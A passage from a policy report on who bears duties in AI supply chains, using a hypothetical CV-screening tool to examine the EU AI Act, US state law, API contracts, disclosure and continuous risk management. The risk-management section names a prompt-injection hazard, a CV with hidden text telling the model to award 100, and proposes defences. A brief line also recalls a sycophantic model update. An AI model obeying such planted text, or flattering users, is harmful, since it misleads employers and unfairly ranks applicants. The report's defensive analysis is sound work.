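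However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company therefore has good reason to include this prohibition in its terms. An employer that ignores it would have all of a provider's duties but hardly any of the information needed to perform them.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

An employer that fine-tunes a model can also become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the employer doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk.

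A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. If the employer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 20,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, the total is:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

Even the lower limit, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is some 1,300 times higher than the employer's fine-tuning would use. The fine-tuning would therefore fall far short of making the employer a model provider, although it probably makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The two tests measure different things. A small amount of training on biased decisions can ruin a hiring tool while barely changing the model's general abilities.

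The chain also affects who supervises the tool. If the model company sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office alone would supervise the tool. National authorities supervise tools that unrelated software firms build on the same model, as well as employers that use either kind of tool.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027 unless a court delays it, also separates the maker's duties from the user's, but requires less of both. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the bill drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the state's 2024 law would have imposed.

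The developer's remaining duties are mostly about information. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes duties concerning intended uses, limitations, risk mitigation and keeping records for three years. Under the 2024 law, the software firm would also have had to summarise its training data, publish an inventory of uses, and tell its customers and the state's Attorney General within 90 days about any discrimination risk it discovered. That reporting duty no longer applies if the firm finds that its tool marks down older applicants.

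The employer must disclose that it used the tool. A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt, and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so applicants cannot sue under it.

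Under civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, California applies ordinary discrimination law to automated hiring rather than giving developers of hiring tools a comparable list of duties. The regulations treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, so a software firm that does this can be liable as if it were an employer. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim.

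Under the Colorado approach, a company knows in advance which documents it has to produce. Under California's, paperwork alone will not protect the software firm, so it has a stronger reason to find out whether its tool discriminates, but it is left unsure how much testing is enough.

### What API contracts add

A small software firm usually gets access to a model by accepting the provider's standard terms. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar standard business terms. Each company supplied its service "as is", left customers to judge whether the output suited their purpose, and capped its liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Each promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed copyright, but made no such promise for discrimination claims. Customers had to cover the company's costs for certain claims, including those arising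 from breaches of its usage policy.

Suppose the software firm pays €30,000 a year for the model, and 400 rejected applicants each win €2,000 from the firm because of a fault in the model. The firm owes €800,000. Even if it could prove that the model company was to blame, it could recover only about €30,000 from that company under such a cap.

Providers' usage policies add conditions on the use of AI in hiring. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review, and Google has a similar rule. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 lists CV screening as a high-risk use and requires a qualified professional to review the output, but only when it goes directly to consumers. That requirement probably does not cover a tool whose scores only a recruiter sees.

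These policies all allow AI in hiring on the condition that a human reviews its work. The model company can hardly check this, since it sees the requests but not whether the recruiter reads the applications. Such a policy is also unlikely to release a chatbot company from its duty to help a new provider under Article 25, because it does not clearly ban high-risk use. EU law generally treats the ranking of applicants as high-risk even when a human reviews the list.

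Contracts can move costs between companies, but an authority can still fine whichever company the law makes responsible. Colorado also voids any clause that indemnifies a party for its own violations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A model company therefore could not use a contract to make a software firm pay for the model company's breach of the Colorado law.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, and regulation strengthens the position of some of them. Reed and colleagues describe the British rules on outsourcing by financial firms. A bank must ensure that its supplier discloses any development that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Because banks could not sign without these terms, outsourcing companies began to offer them as a package.

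The software firm cannot cite such a rule until December 2027, when it can rely on the Act's requirement of a written agreement with its suppliers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts will solve the problem, because confidentiality limits what suppliers will disclose and because customers can only request information they already know they need. They also expect suppliers to resist making promises about AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

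### A case in which the principles disagree

Suppose the hiring tool gives low scores to qualified women returning to work after raising children. The model company noticed in testing that the model scores applicants lower for gaps in employment, but did not mention it. As in the earlier example, the software firm told the model to disregard gaps, and the employer added a criterion favouring continuous experience. In a year, 2,000 people apply. The employer saves €20,000 in recruiters' time, the software firm earns €6,000, and the model company earns about €30.

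| Principle: the duty should fall on whoever … | Points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| has control | Employer | It can delete its criterion today |
| has knowledge | Model company | Only it knows how the model treats gaps |
| can best prevent the harm | Software firm | It can test such criteria once for all its customers |
| benefits | Employer | It saves the most money |
| can pay | Model company | It is by far the richest |

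Ability to pay is a weak guide to who should do the testing. The model company has never seen the criterion, and if it were responsible for every such case in return for €30, it might ban hiring tools or charge everyone more. Ability to pay matters more once the harm has happened, because a right to compensation from a bankrupt firm is worthless. The women gained nothing from the tool, which is a good reason why they should not bear the loss, but knowing who benefited doesn't identify who could have prevented it.

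Control seems a more promising basis for accountability, but the employer had no reason to think its criterion would do so much damage. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In this case nobody had enough of both. The model company knew about the tendency, the employer controlled the criterion, and the software firm had tested its instructions without knowing about the tendency or controlling the criterion.

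Prevention should therefore start with the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accident law in 1970. Here that is the software firm, which could run its 500 test CVs with and without a set of typical employer criteria and block the criteria that distort the scores. It could do this much better if the model company had told it about the gaps, so the duty to test has to come with a duty on others to tell the tester what they know.

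### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome but each contribution may be too small or too innocent to justify blaming anyone for the whole. In AI supply chains, Reed and colleagues find that the organisation using a system may not know its risks because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because suppliers don't know they have created a risk, or because the risk arises only when the parts work together.

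Data protection authorities have held organisations responsible for the AI systems they use. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and defended it by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and acts on its output is responsible for the result.

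This is simple, and it stops an organisation from blaming its software. But it works less well when the user couldn't have discovered the fault. Reed and colleagues also see a perverse incentive, because an organisation that monitors its system closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Punishing only known faults would reward carelessness, so the law also has to punish failure to monitor. Article 26 partly does this by making monitoring a duty.

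### Should most duties fall on model companies?

One way to address the problem of many hands is to put most duties on the companies that train the models. These companies are few, and they have more money and expertise than almost any of their customers. A fault in one model can appear in thousands of products, so correcting it once may do more good than thousands of separate tests. Reed and colleagues worry about such shared faults in finance, where many firms rely on the same few models and could all make the same mistake at once.

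The usual reply is that only deployers and users know the context in which a model is used. A model company can document a bias in its training data, but Reed and colleagues note that it probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using the model will differ between Frankfurt and London. In the hiring case, even if the model company had corrected how the model treated employment gaps, the employer's criterion would still have harmed the same women. Heavy duties might also lead model companies to refuse all sensitive uses, including those that would have helped people.

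Both arguments are right, but about different faults. The company that trained a model is best placed to find a tendency that appears in every product built on it, but finding the effect of an employer's criterion is best left to somebody who can see the criterion. Reed and colleagues take a similar view and would keep the user as the main responsible party, but extend duties to suppliers according to each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Microsoft funded their research, but as a large supplier of AI it would hardly gain from the new duties they propose.

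The EU follows this division only roughly. The software firm has the heaviest duties and, if it is small, the least power to get what it needs to meet them. Nobody can yet measure whether the EU's arrangement leads to better hiring tools than Colorado's or California's.

Britain has a narrower way to regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if the company's failure could threaten financial stability. A designated company must assess itself every year and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expect the major model companies to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them. They also warn that foreign governments may object, and that a model company could face dozens of overlapping national regimes.

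### Agents that choose their own suppliers

All these schemes depend on somebody being able to list the companies in the chain. This is harder with an AI agent, because the user sets only a goal and the agent chooses the steps, which may include calling other programs or AI services. Suppose the software firm turns its hiring tool into an agent. For one nurse, the agent looks up a professional register and sends a foreign diploma to a translation service. For the next, it sends the references to another company's agent for assessment. The two applications have passed through different supply chains, and the software firm may not have chosen either.

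The Commission's draft guidelines treat connected and agentic systems as high-risk if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to lawyers at Arthur Cox. The firm would therefore remain responsible for the whole ranking even if it split the work into small tasks. But it cannot sign the written agreement the Act requires with a translation service it has never heard of. If the agent accepts that service's standard terms on its own, the firm may have a contract, but probably not one that gives it the information and help it needs.

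Reed and colleagues think that reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and they want technical limits on what an agent can do. The firm could restrict the agent to a list of approved services, sign an agreement with each, and log every call. This takes away some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. It also controls only the services the agent calls directly, and an approved translation service may itself run on an agent that calls others. The firm would have to require each approved service to keep a similar list, but could do little to check that it did.

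## What information passes along the supply chain, and what is withheld

Even without agents, a company in an AI supply chain usually knows only the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who contributes or what they do. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the accountability horizon. The software firm in the hiring case knows the model company and may know which cloud host the model company uses, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data.

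### The accountability horizon

Limited visibility along the supply chain makes it hard to assess risks. To judge how a hiring tool might harm an applicant, somebody has to know both how its makers built it and how employers use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows or controls enough of both to assess the risks reliably, so risk management may be the wrong basis for regulating such chains.

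Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how much real companies can find out about the rest of their supply chain. They also wrote before the AI Act's duties to pass on information were final. Their conclusion holds only if companies can't pass the missing knowledge along the chain, so it depends largely on how well those duties work.

Suppliers and customers often know equally little about each other. Companies that sell access to hosted models make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) adds that the provider of a web service may not know that an AI agent is using its results in a high-risk system, because the connection arises only while the agent is running.

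A model company that doesn't know about the hiring tool has no reason to test how its model treats career breaks, and cannot warn the software firm if it finds a problem. It may also keep the wrong records. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an organisation doesn't know what to keep, or in what form, if it doesn't know who will ask it for an explanation. For example, a host might delete its server settings after a month, even though they could have explained a rejected applicant's score.

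### What the software firm needs and what it receives

Schnurr proposes what suppliers could share to help a provider meet each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The table compares his proposals with what a small firm on standard terms can typically expect to receive.

| Part of the firm's file | What it needs from suppliers | What it usually receives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Known risks, safeguards, extent of testing | Intended uses, usage policy, a report on general risks |
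| Data governance | Type and quality of training data, known gaps, results of bias checks | A broad description of the data and its origins |
| Accuracy and robustness | Performance, how much it varies, what makes it worse | Scores on general benchmarks |
| Logs | Records of how the model ran | Only its own record of requests and answers |
| Monitoring after release | Changes, newly found risks, fixes | Version names, retirement dates, sometimes a changelog |

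Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation that Article 53 requires from the model company. These include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, its architecture and size, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results for particular uses such as recruitment. Companies that sign the code of practice use a standard form for this documentation and promise to answer further requests from downstream firms, normally within 14 days. Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point, but a firm with a high-risk system may need more, because the form applies to every general-purpose model.

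Model companies also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. A system card may include results on social bias in general, but is unlikely to cover the ranking of nurses' CVs.

The firm can fill some of these gaps itself. For example, it can measure the finished tool's accuracy on its 500 test CVs without help from the model company. Suppliers' information matters most when a test fails and the firm has to find the cause, or when the tool has a weakness that the firm's tests would not reveal.

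### What model companies disclose to the public

The most systematic measure of public disclosure is a yearly index of companies that develop large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
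|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Most published evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, the software firm can't tell whether a high benchmark score reflects ability or memorized answers.

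The fall in scores from 2024 probably overstates how much information companies have withdrawn, because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies. They also had to gather information on six companies themselves, and companies that submitted their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

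Several of the index's indicators cover what the software firm would like to know, such as whether a company publishes a changelog, its system prompt, and the numerical precision at which it serves the model. The index counts only public information. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, but a small firm on standard terms often has little other information.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and they may be more open because those customers ask questions. This explanation is plausible, but the index covers only 13 companies, too few to establish it.

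### Article 25(4) and how information should travel

From December 2027, the software firm can ask for more under the written agreement that the Act requires it to have with its suppliers. Article 25(4) applies this requirement to anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system, and it covers technical access as well as information. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

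The Act does not specify what should happen when suppliers have suppliers of their own. Schnurr compares two arrangements. In a bilateral one, the software firm would make separate agreements with the model company, the cloud host and everyone else who contributes to the tool. In a step-by-step one, the firm would deal only with the model company, which would get the necessary information from the host and pass it on.

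The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, because it mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. But Recital 88 refers to components that the provider itself has incorporated, which fits the step-by-step arrangement better. Schnurr prefers the step-by-step arrangement because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a company it can't identify, and neighbouring companies already have contracts with each other. Under this arrangement, however, Article 25(4) does not clearly oblige the host to answer the model company. Schnurr wants the authorities to explain how far up the chain the duty extends.

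He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could exclude high-risk uses in its terms, unless its marketing or conduct showed that it knew of and accepted such a use. The provider could ask only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation, and could ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks. It would therefore ask many more questions about the model that scores applicants than about a service that converts CVs from one file format to another.

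Some limit is sensible, because a supplier with thousands of customers could receive so many speculative requests that it answers important ones late. But a firm may struggle to show that it needs information it doesn't know exists. The software firm is unlikely to ask for a test on career breaks unless it already suspects a problem. Schnurr therefore recommends that agreements combine "pull", where the provider asks, with "push", where the supplier sends information unprompted. As with his paper on modifications, Apple and Microsoft supported the series, and large suppliers would benefit from the limits he proposes.

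To protect trade secrets, Schnurr would send information through three channels according to its sensitivity:

- **Public:** what a component does, how it works in general, and which version the description covers
- **Bilateral, in confidence:** test methods, performance, and answers about a particular use
- **Through a regulator or trusted third party:** security weaknesses, internal procedures and details of where the data came from

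In the last case, the regulator or third party would check the information and keep it confidential. A contract could probably provide for a third party that reports its findings to the software firm. Sending information to a regulator instead of the firm would be a bigger step, because under Article 25(4) the supplier's duty is to help the firm.

### A request that stops halfway

Suppose the cloud host cuts numerical precision in March without announcing it, and applicants returning from a career break lose six points on average. In May the employer notices that hardly any of them reach an interview, and asks why.

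| Who asks whom | Question | What the company asked knows | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer asks software firm | Why do these applicants score lower? | Its instructions have not changed, and its test CVs confirm the drop | The drop is real, and the firm will ask its supplier |
| Software firm asks model company | Has the model changed, and how does it treat career breaks? | The weights are the same, but an internal test found that the model marks down gaps in employment | The model has not changed, and the system card has general results on bias |
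| Model company asks host | Have there been any faults since March? | It lowered the precision to save money | There were no faults, and the service met its targets for speed and availability |

Each answer is accurate but incomplete, and the employer still doesn't know why the scores fell. The model company does not fully answer the question about career breaks because it treats its internal test as confidential. The host does not disclose the lower precision because it does not regard it as a fault and has no contractual duty to announce it. Monitoring the endpoint might have shown the firm in March that something had changed, but not what it was.

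Article 25(4) would help the firm more with the model company than with the host. The firm has to record its tool's accuracy for particular groups, so it could argue that it needs the internal test result, which the model company could share in confidence. The firm has no contract with the host, so it would depend on the model company having negotiated a right to be told about changes in precision.

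The applicant is even further away, but has one right under EU data protection law that can help. Cobbe and colleagues cite an EU Court of Justice ruling that people may ask an organisation to identify the recipients of their personal data. If the employer doesn't know a recipient's name, it may give only a category, so the applicant might learn the software firm's name, but only that unnamed "cloud services" also received the CV.

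### What practitioners assume about each other

Companies rely on each other even when information is missing. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews of 30 minutes to an hour with 71 people who build, sell, buy or use products based on large language models. To avoid steering participants, the interviewers asked about daily work and relations with other companies, and asked directly about trust only if the participant had mentioned it.

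Some participants wrongly assumed that somebody else had made a product trustworthy. A product manager described the belief that a difficulty is "someone else's problem down the line", so nobody ever deals with it. A customer service agent at a provider said there was no time in early test sessions to make sure every tester knew the product's limits, so the provider trusted the customer to explain them.

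Some customers trusted a new language-model product because of the provider's reputation, not evidence about the product. They had been satisfied with the provider's older software, which did not use language models. One manager who did this wondered whether "trust but verify" would be wiser. Some buyers never reconsidered their first judgement because they didn't know that suppliers update their models.

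A lack of information can also cause unjustified distrust. One customer rejected a service because of the model's raw answers, not understanding that a separate filter could catch the bad ones. Three developers who knew about updates permanently distrusted the service because any update might make it worse.

These interviews show how mistaken trust arises, but not how common it is. The 71 participants came from 12 organisations, and two providers employed 48 of them, according to Balayn and colleagues' published participant list. The team recruited participants through its own professional network, and several of its members worked for ServiceNow, a company that sells such products.

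### How explanations degrade

Information can also lose accuracy as it passes along the supply chain, even if everyone shares it willingly. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a hypothetical hiring tool that uses other companies' models. One model might extract text from a CV, another might turn the text into a skills rating, and the tool might then use that rating to score the applicant.

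A common way to explain such a score is to change each input slightly and estimate how much the score moves. Each company can do this for its own model but must rely on its suppliers to explain theirs. It then multiplies the effects together, following the chain rule. If an extra year of experience raises the skills rating by 2 points, and each of those points raises the hiring score by 3, an extra year raises the hiring score by 6 points.

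Small errors multiply as well. If both companies overestimate their effect by 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21 per cent too high. With five companies making the same error, it would be 61 per cent too high. Hopkins and colleagues prove a more general result for a chain of *d* models, using the average squared error:

error at the end ≤ *C*^(*d*−1) × error at the top + *D* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2))

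The constants *C* and *D* depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs and on the size of each company's own estimation errors. If *C* is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The limit is tight, so a more careful proof could not lower it in general.

The researchers then simulated chains of small neural networks trained on artificial data. For each case, they compared the explanation assembled along the chain with one computed with access to every model. The two explanations differed more when the chain was longer or each model had more suppliers. Rejected applicants who followed the assembled explanation also had to change more about their applications to reverse the decision than those who followed the explanation computed with full access.

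The networks were tiny. The hiring tool in this report's running example also works differently, because a single language model writes both the score and its explanation. The software firm can avoid the problem by testing the finished tool directly, although this may take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation. The result matters more for products that combine several companies' models. It also suggests a weakness in the step-by-step arrangement that Schnurr prefers. A company can forward a test report unchanged, but it may introduce errors whenever it summarises or reinterprets what its supplier told it.

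### Hidden instructions and bias

The model company and the software firm may each add a system prompt that the other cannot see, and the user then adds a message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters which of these layers contains a piece of information.

Researchers told six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians or socialists. They put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. In one experiment, the models described each group, and a program rated how negative the descriptions were. In another, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for a transplant, by priority in each of 40 scenarios.

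The negativity of the descriptions generally varied more from one kind of user to another when the information was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and practically absent for GPT-4o mini. Putting the information in the system prompt also moved the rankings further from those the models gave without any information about the user, except with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked one transplant patient above another when the system prompt said the user was Black, but reversed their order when the same information came from the user. The information concerned only the person asking, so it should not have affected how the patients were ranked.

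A similar effect in the hiring tool would be hard to trace. The software firm might add a sentence about the employer's religious character to make the explanations sound appropriate, and that sentence might also change the ranking of applicants. The recruiter would not see the sentence.

However, the study does not isolate the effect of position as well as its title implies. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message contained only the identity. The extra instruction may account for part of the difference. The models date from 2024, and Neumann and colleagues did not stack instructions from several real companies. Their recommendation that auditors examine system prompts as part of the product still makes sense.

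### Inventories, contracts and access for assessors

One proposed remedy is an inventory of an AI system's components, similar to the ingredient list on packaged food. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) explains how food companies trace contamination. Each manufacturer records its suppliers and their batch numbers, so if somebody finds a bad ingredient, the manufacturer can alert the supplier, who can warn everyone else who bought from the same batch.

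Software companies already exchange inventories of software components in two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both now have fields for a model's training data, origin and licence. A working group at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, is adapting them further for AI. A British project, TAIBOM, aims to cover the whole AI supply chain, but in 2025 it was still working on single neural networks.

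Sheh and Geappen propose a simpler list for organisations with little expertise. It divides an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and records who created, hosts, combines or uses each part. In the hiring example, the software firm would at least know whom to ask about the servers. The firm could use the list to explain the falling scores only if it also had an entry for numerical precision and the host had updated that entry in March.

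An inventory of parts is not enough to predict how they will behave together. Sheh and Geappen compare an inventory to an ingredients list, and a model card (a short document on a model's performance and intended uses) to a nutrition label. The comparison to an ingredients list is also imperfect. Hopkins and colleagues liken AI components to a blended soup, because once a company has fine-tuned a model on new data, nobody can easily separate the effects of the original model and the new data.

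Model contract terms could make suppliers keep such information current. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office's voluntary terms specify what a supplier should share for each of the Act's requirements, and through which channel. They should also set out what happens if a supplier can't or won't answer. For the hiring tool, the most useful term might require the supplier to give notice of any change in weights, precision or serving software, and to obtain the same notice from the host. But voluntary terms will not give a small firm more bargaining power. A model company that won't negotiate its contract can ignore them or exclude high-risk uses altogether.

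Deeper access for outside assessors would help where a supplier refuses to share information with customers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that assessors who can only send questions to a model will miss faults. With access to the weights and internal documents, they can search for failures more efficiently and see how the company trained and tested the model. They can work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, so the company doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model.

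In the hiring case, documents would be more useful than the model's weights. An assessor who could read the model company's test on career breaks and the host's record of settings could explain most of the drop in an afternoon. The software firm would have to trust the assessor's word, and someone would have to pay for the assessment. Access is still uneven, and Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

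### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and details of its filters could help people get around them. This is a strong argument for keeping unfixed vulnerabilities out of public documents, but a much weaker one for withholding the date of a software change or the results of a test on career breaks, which would be little use to an attacker.

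Cost is a more general concern. A model company with thousands of customers can't investigate every one of their products, and Schnurr also worries that heavy duties could drive suppliers out of valuable high-risk uses, for example in medicine. However, much of what the software firm needs, such as change notices, is the same for every customer. Questions about a particular product take more work to answer, so it is reasonable to expect the firm to do its own tests first and show why it still needs help.

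Trade secrets are the hardest objection to settle, because the supplier usually decides what counts as one. Under Recital 88, suppliers' duty to help should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. A company's choice of training data may give it much of its advantage over competitors, and even performance figures can be commercially sensitive. But the software firm needs to know that the model scores applicants lower for gaps in employment, and the model company can disclose that without revealing how it trained the model. The firm rarely needs the data or the weights.

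## Continuous risk management, step by step

If a supplier doesn't explain a change, the software firm and the employer can still notice its effects by monitoring the hiring tool in use. The EU AI Act makes such monitoring part of a wider duty to manage risk, which *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to do as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate risks, take measures against them, and reassess when evidence from actual use reveals something new. That evidence comes from the post-market monitoring required by Article 72 in *Chapter IX*.

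NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, covers similar work under four headings. "Map" means working out how a system could cause harm, "measure" means testing and monitoring it, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results. "Govern" means giving people the authority, time and instructions to do all this. For the hiring tool, the work comes down to seven jobs:

| Job | Who does it | What it produces | EU AI Act | NIST heading |
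|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Software firm, after asking employers | Hazard list | Article 9 | Map |
| Set measures and limits | Software firm; employer for its own criteria and cut-off | Limits, each with an agreed response | Article 9 | Measure, manage |
| Test each version before release | Software firm | Dated test report | Article 9 | Measure |
| Release to a few users first | Software firm, with willing employers | Comparison of old and new versions | No explicit duty | Manage |
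| Sample and review live cases | Both | Weekly error rate | Articles 26 and 72 | Measure |
| Act on an alarm | Software firm corrects the tool; employer can stop using it | Record of what they did and why | Articles 20 and 26 | Manage |
| Accept or reject the remaining risk | A named manager at each company | Signed decision with a review date | Article 9, for the provider | Manage |

### Hazards, measures and limits

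The software firm starts by asking what could go wrong, for whom, how badly and how often. Its list might include qualified women who lose points for a career break, a CV containing an invisible instruction to the model to award 100, and a recruiter who stops opening applications that score below 60. The firm must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Age matters for shop jobs because some applicants may be 17. The firm also has to ask employers for information it lacks, such as how long a recruiter spends on each application.

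The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. For example, the firm could change what recruiters see on the screen to discourage them from trusting the score too much, but it can do little about an employer that secretly discards every application from one neighbourhood.

Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The firm should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, for example by stripping invisible text from every CV before the model processes it. If it can't remove a risk, it adds safeguards, such as blocking employer criteria that distort the scores. It also has to inform employers about the risks and, where appropriate, train them. The firm must take into account that the measures can interfere with one another. For example, deleting dates from CVs would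 make it harder for the model to infer an applicant's age, but would also hide how much experience the applicant has.

A limit is a number that triggers an agreed response. The firm might decide that a senior developer must investigate within two working days if the weekly error rate exceeds a certain level, and that a large gap between age groups stops a release. The Act requires the firm to choose its measures and thresholds before testing. Otherwise it could look at the results first and pick a threshold that the tool already meets.

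Many organisations seem to lack such rules. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on practitioners' views from three NIST workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and how far a system should be allowed to deviate from it. One said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

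### Testing and releasing a new version

Before each release, the software firm runs a regression test: it puts the same cases through the old and new versions to find anything that used to work and no longer does. Comparing only the total error counts can be misleading. Suppose the old version misjudges 25 of the firm's 500 test CVs and the new one misjudges 20. If 12 of those 20 errors are new and nine of the new ones concern applicants over 50, the firm has probably introduced an age bias, even though the total fell.

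Test cases also become less informative over time, because developers gradually adjust the tool to the cases they know. The firm can add new cases based on mistakes found in live use and keep some cases hidden from the developers. Bisconti and Galisai recommend regularly updating collections of stress tests and having testers who are organisationally independent of the developers attack the system.

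The firm can then try the new version without affecting any applicant. In this "shadow" mode, both versions score each application, but the recruiter sees only the old score, and reviewers study the cases where the scores differ. If the results are good, the firm releases the new version to five of its 100 customers for two weeks, then to 25, then to everyone. It should divide the release by employer or by vacancy, so that people competing for the same job are scored by the same version. It also needs to be able to return to the old version, which may depend on whether the model company still offers the old model.

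Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require staged release when nobody knows the right safety threshold in advance. Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it reveals only the kinds of fault that somebody looks for. For example, OpenAI first tried its sycophantic update of GPT-4o on a small group of users, who liked it.

### Reviewing live cases

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider describes all this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical file.

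The plan has no official template yet. The Commission was due to adopt a binding one by 2 February 2026, but the July 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A software firm that waits for the template will have three months to finish its plan before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

The employer has to follow the firm's instructions when it monitors the tool, so the instructions should explain how many cases to review, how to review them and where to send the results. A reviewer could judge how well an applicant fits the job before seeing the tool's score, and then compare that judgment with the score. A reviewer who saw the score first would be tempted to agree with it. The sample also has to include low-scoring applicants, because a review of only those who reached an interview would miss suitable people the tool had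 ranked near the bottom.

Rao and colleagues think organisations should monitor five things besides error rates: whether the infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. For the hiring tool, this might mean measuring how often recruiters overrule a score, or counting CVs with hidden instructions.

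When a limit triggers an alarm, somebody has to be able to act on it. The software firm can restore the previous version or disable a criterion, and the employer can go back to ranking applications by hand. Both should decide in advance who has this authority when the usual manager is away. Good logs make it easier to find the cause. Bisconti and Galisai want them to include inputs and outputs, the model version, and any calls to other tools.

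### Accepting the remaining risk

No set of measures will remove every risk from the hiring tool. Article 9 requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, to be acceptable, but it doesn't specify a level. A manager at the software firm might accept a 5 per cent error rate for warehouse jobs if a recruiter reads every application, but reject the same rate for nursing jobs. The manager signs the decision, gives reasons and sets a date to review it.

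The employer must then make its own decision, because it knows how its recruiters work and how many people apply. NIST's framework helps with this by recommending that providers document the risks that remain for buyers and users. Bisconti and Galisai propose keeping this information in an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim about the system and a statement of the residual risk. The provider would update it when the system is retrained or when the data or conditions of use change.

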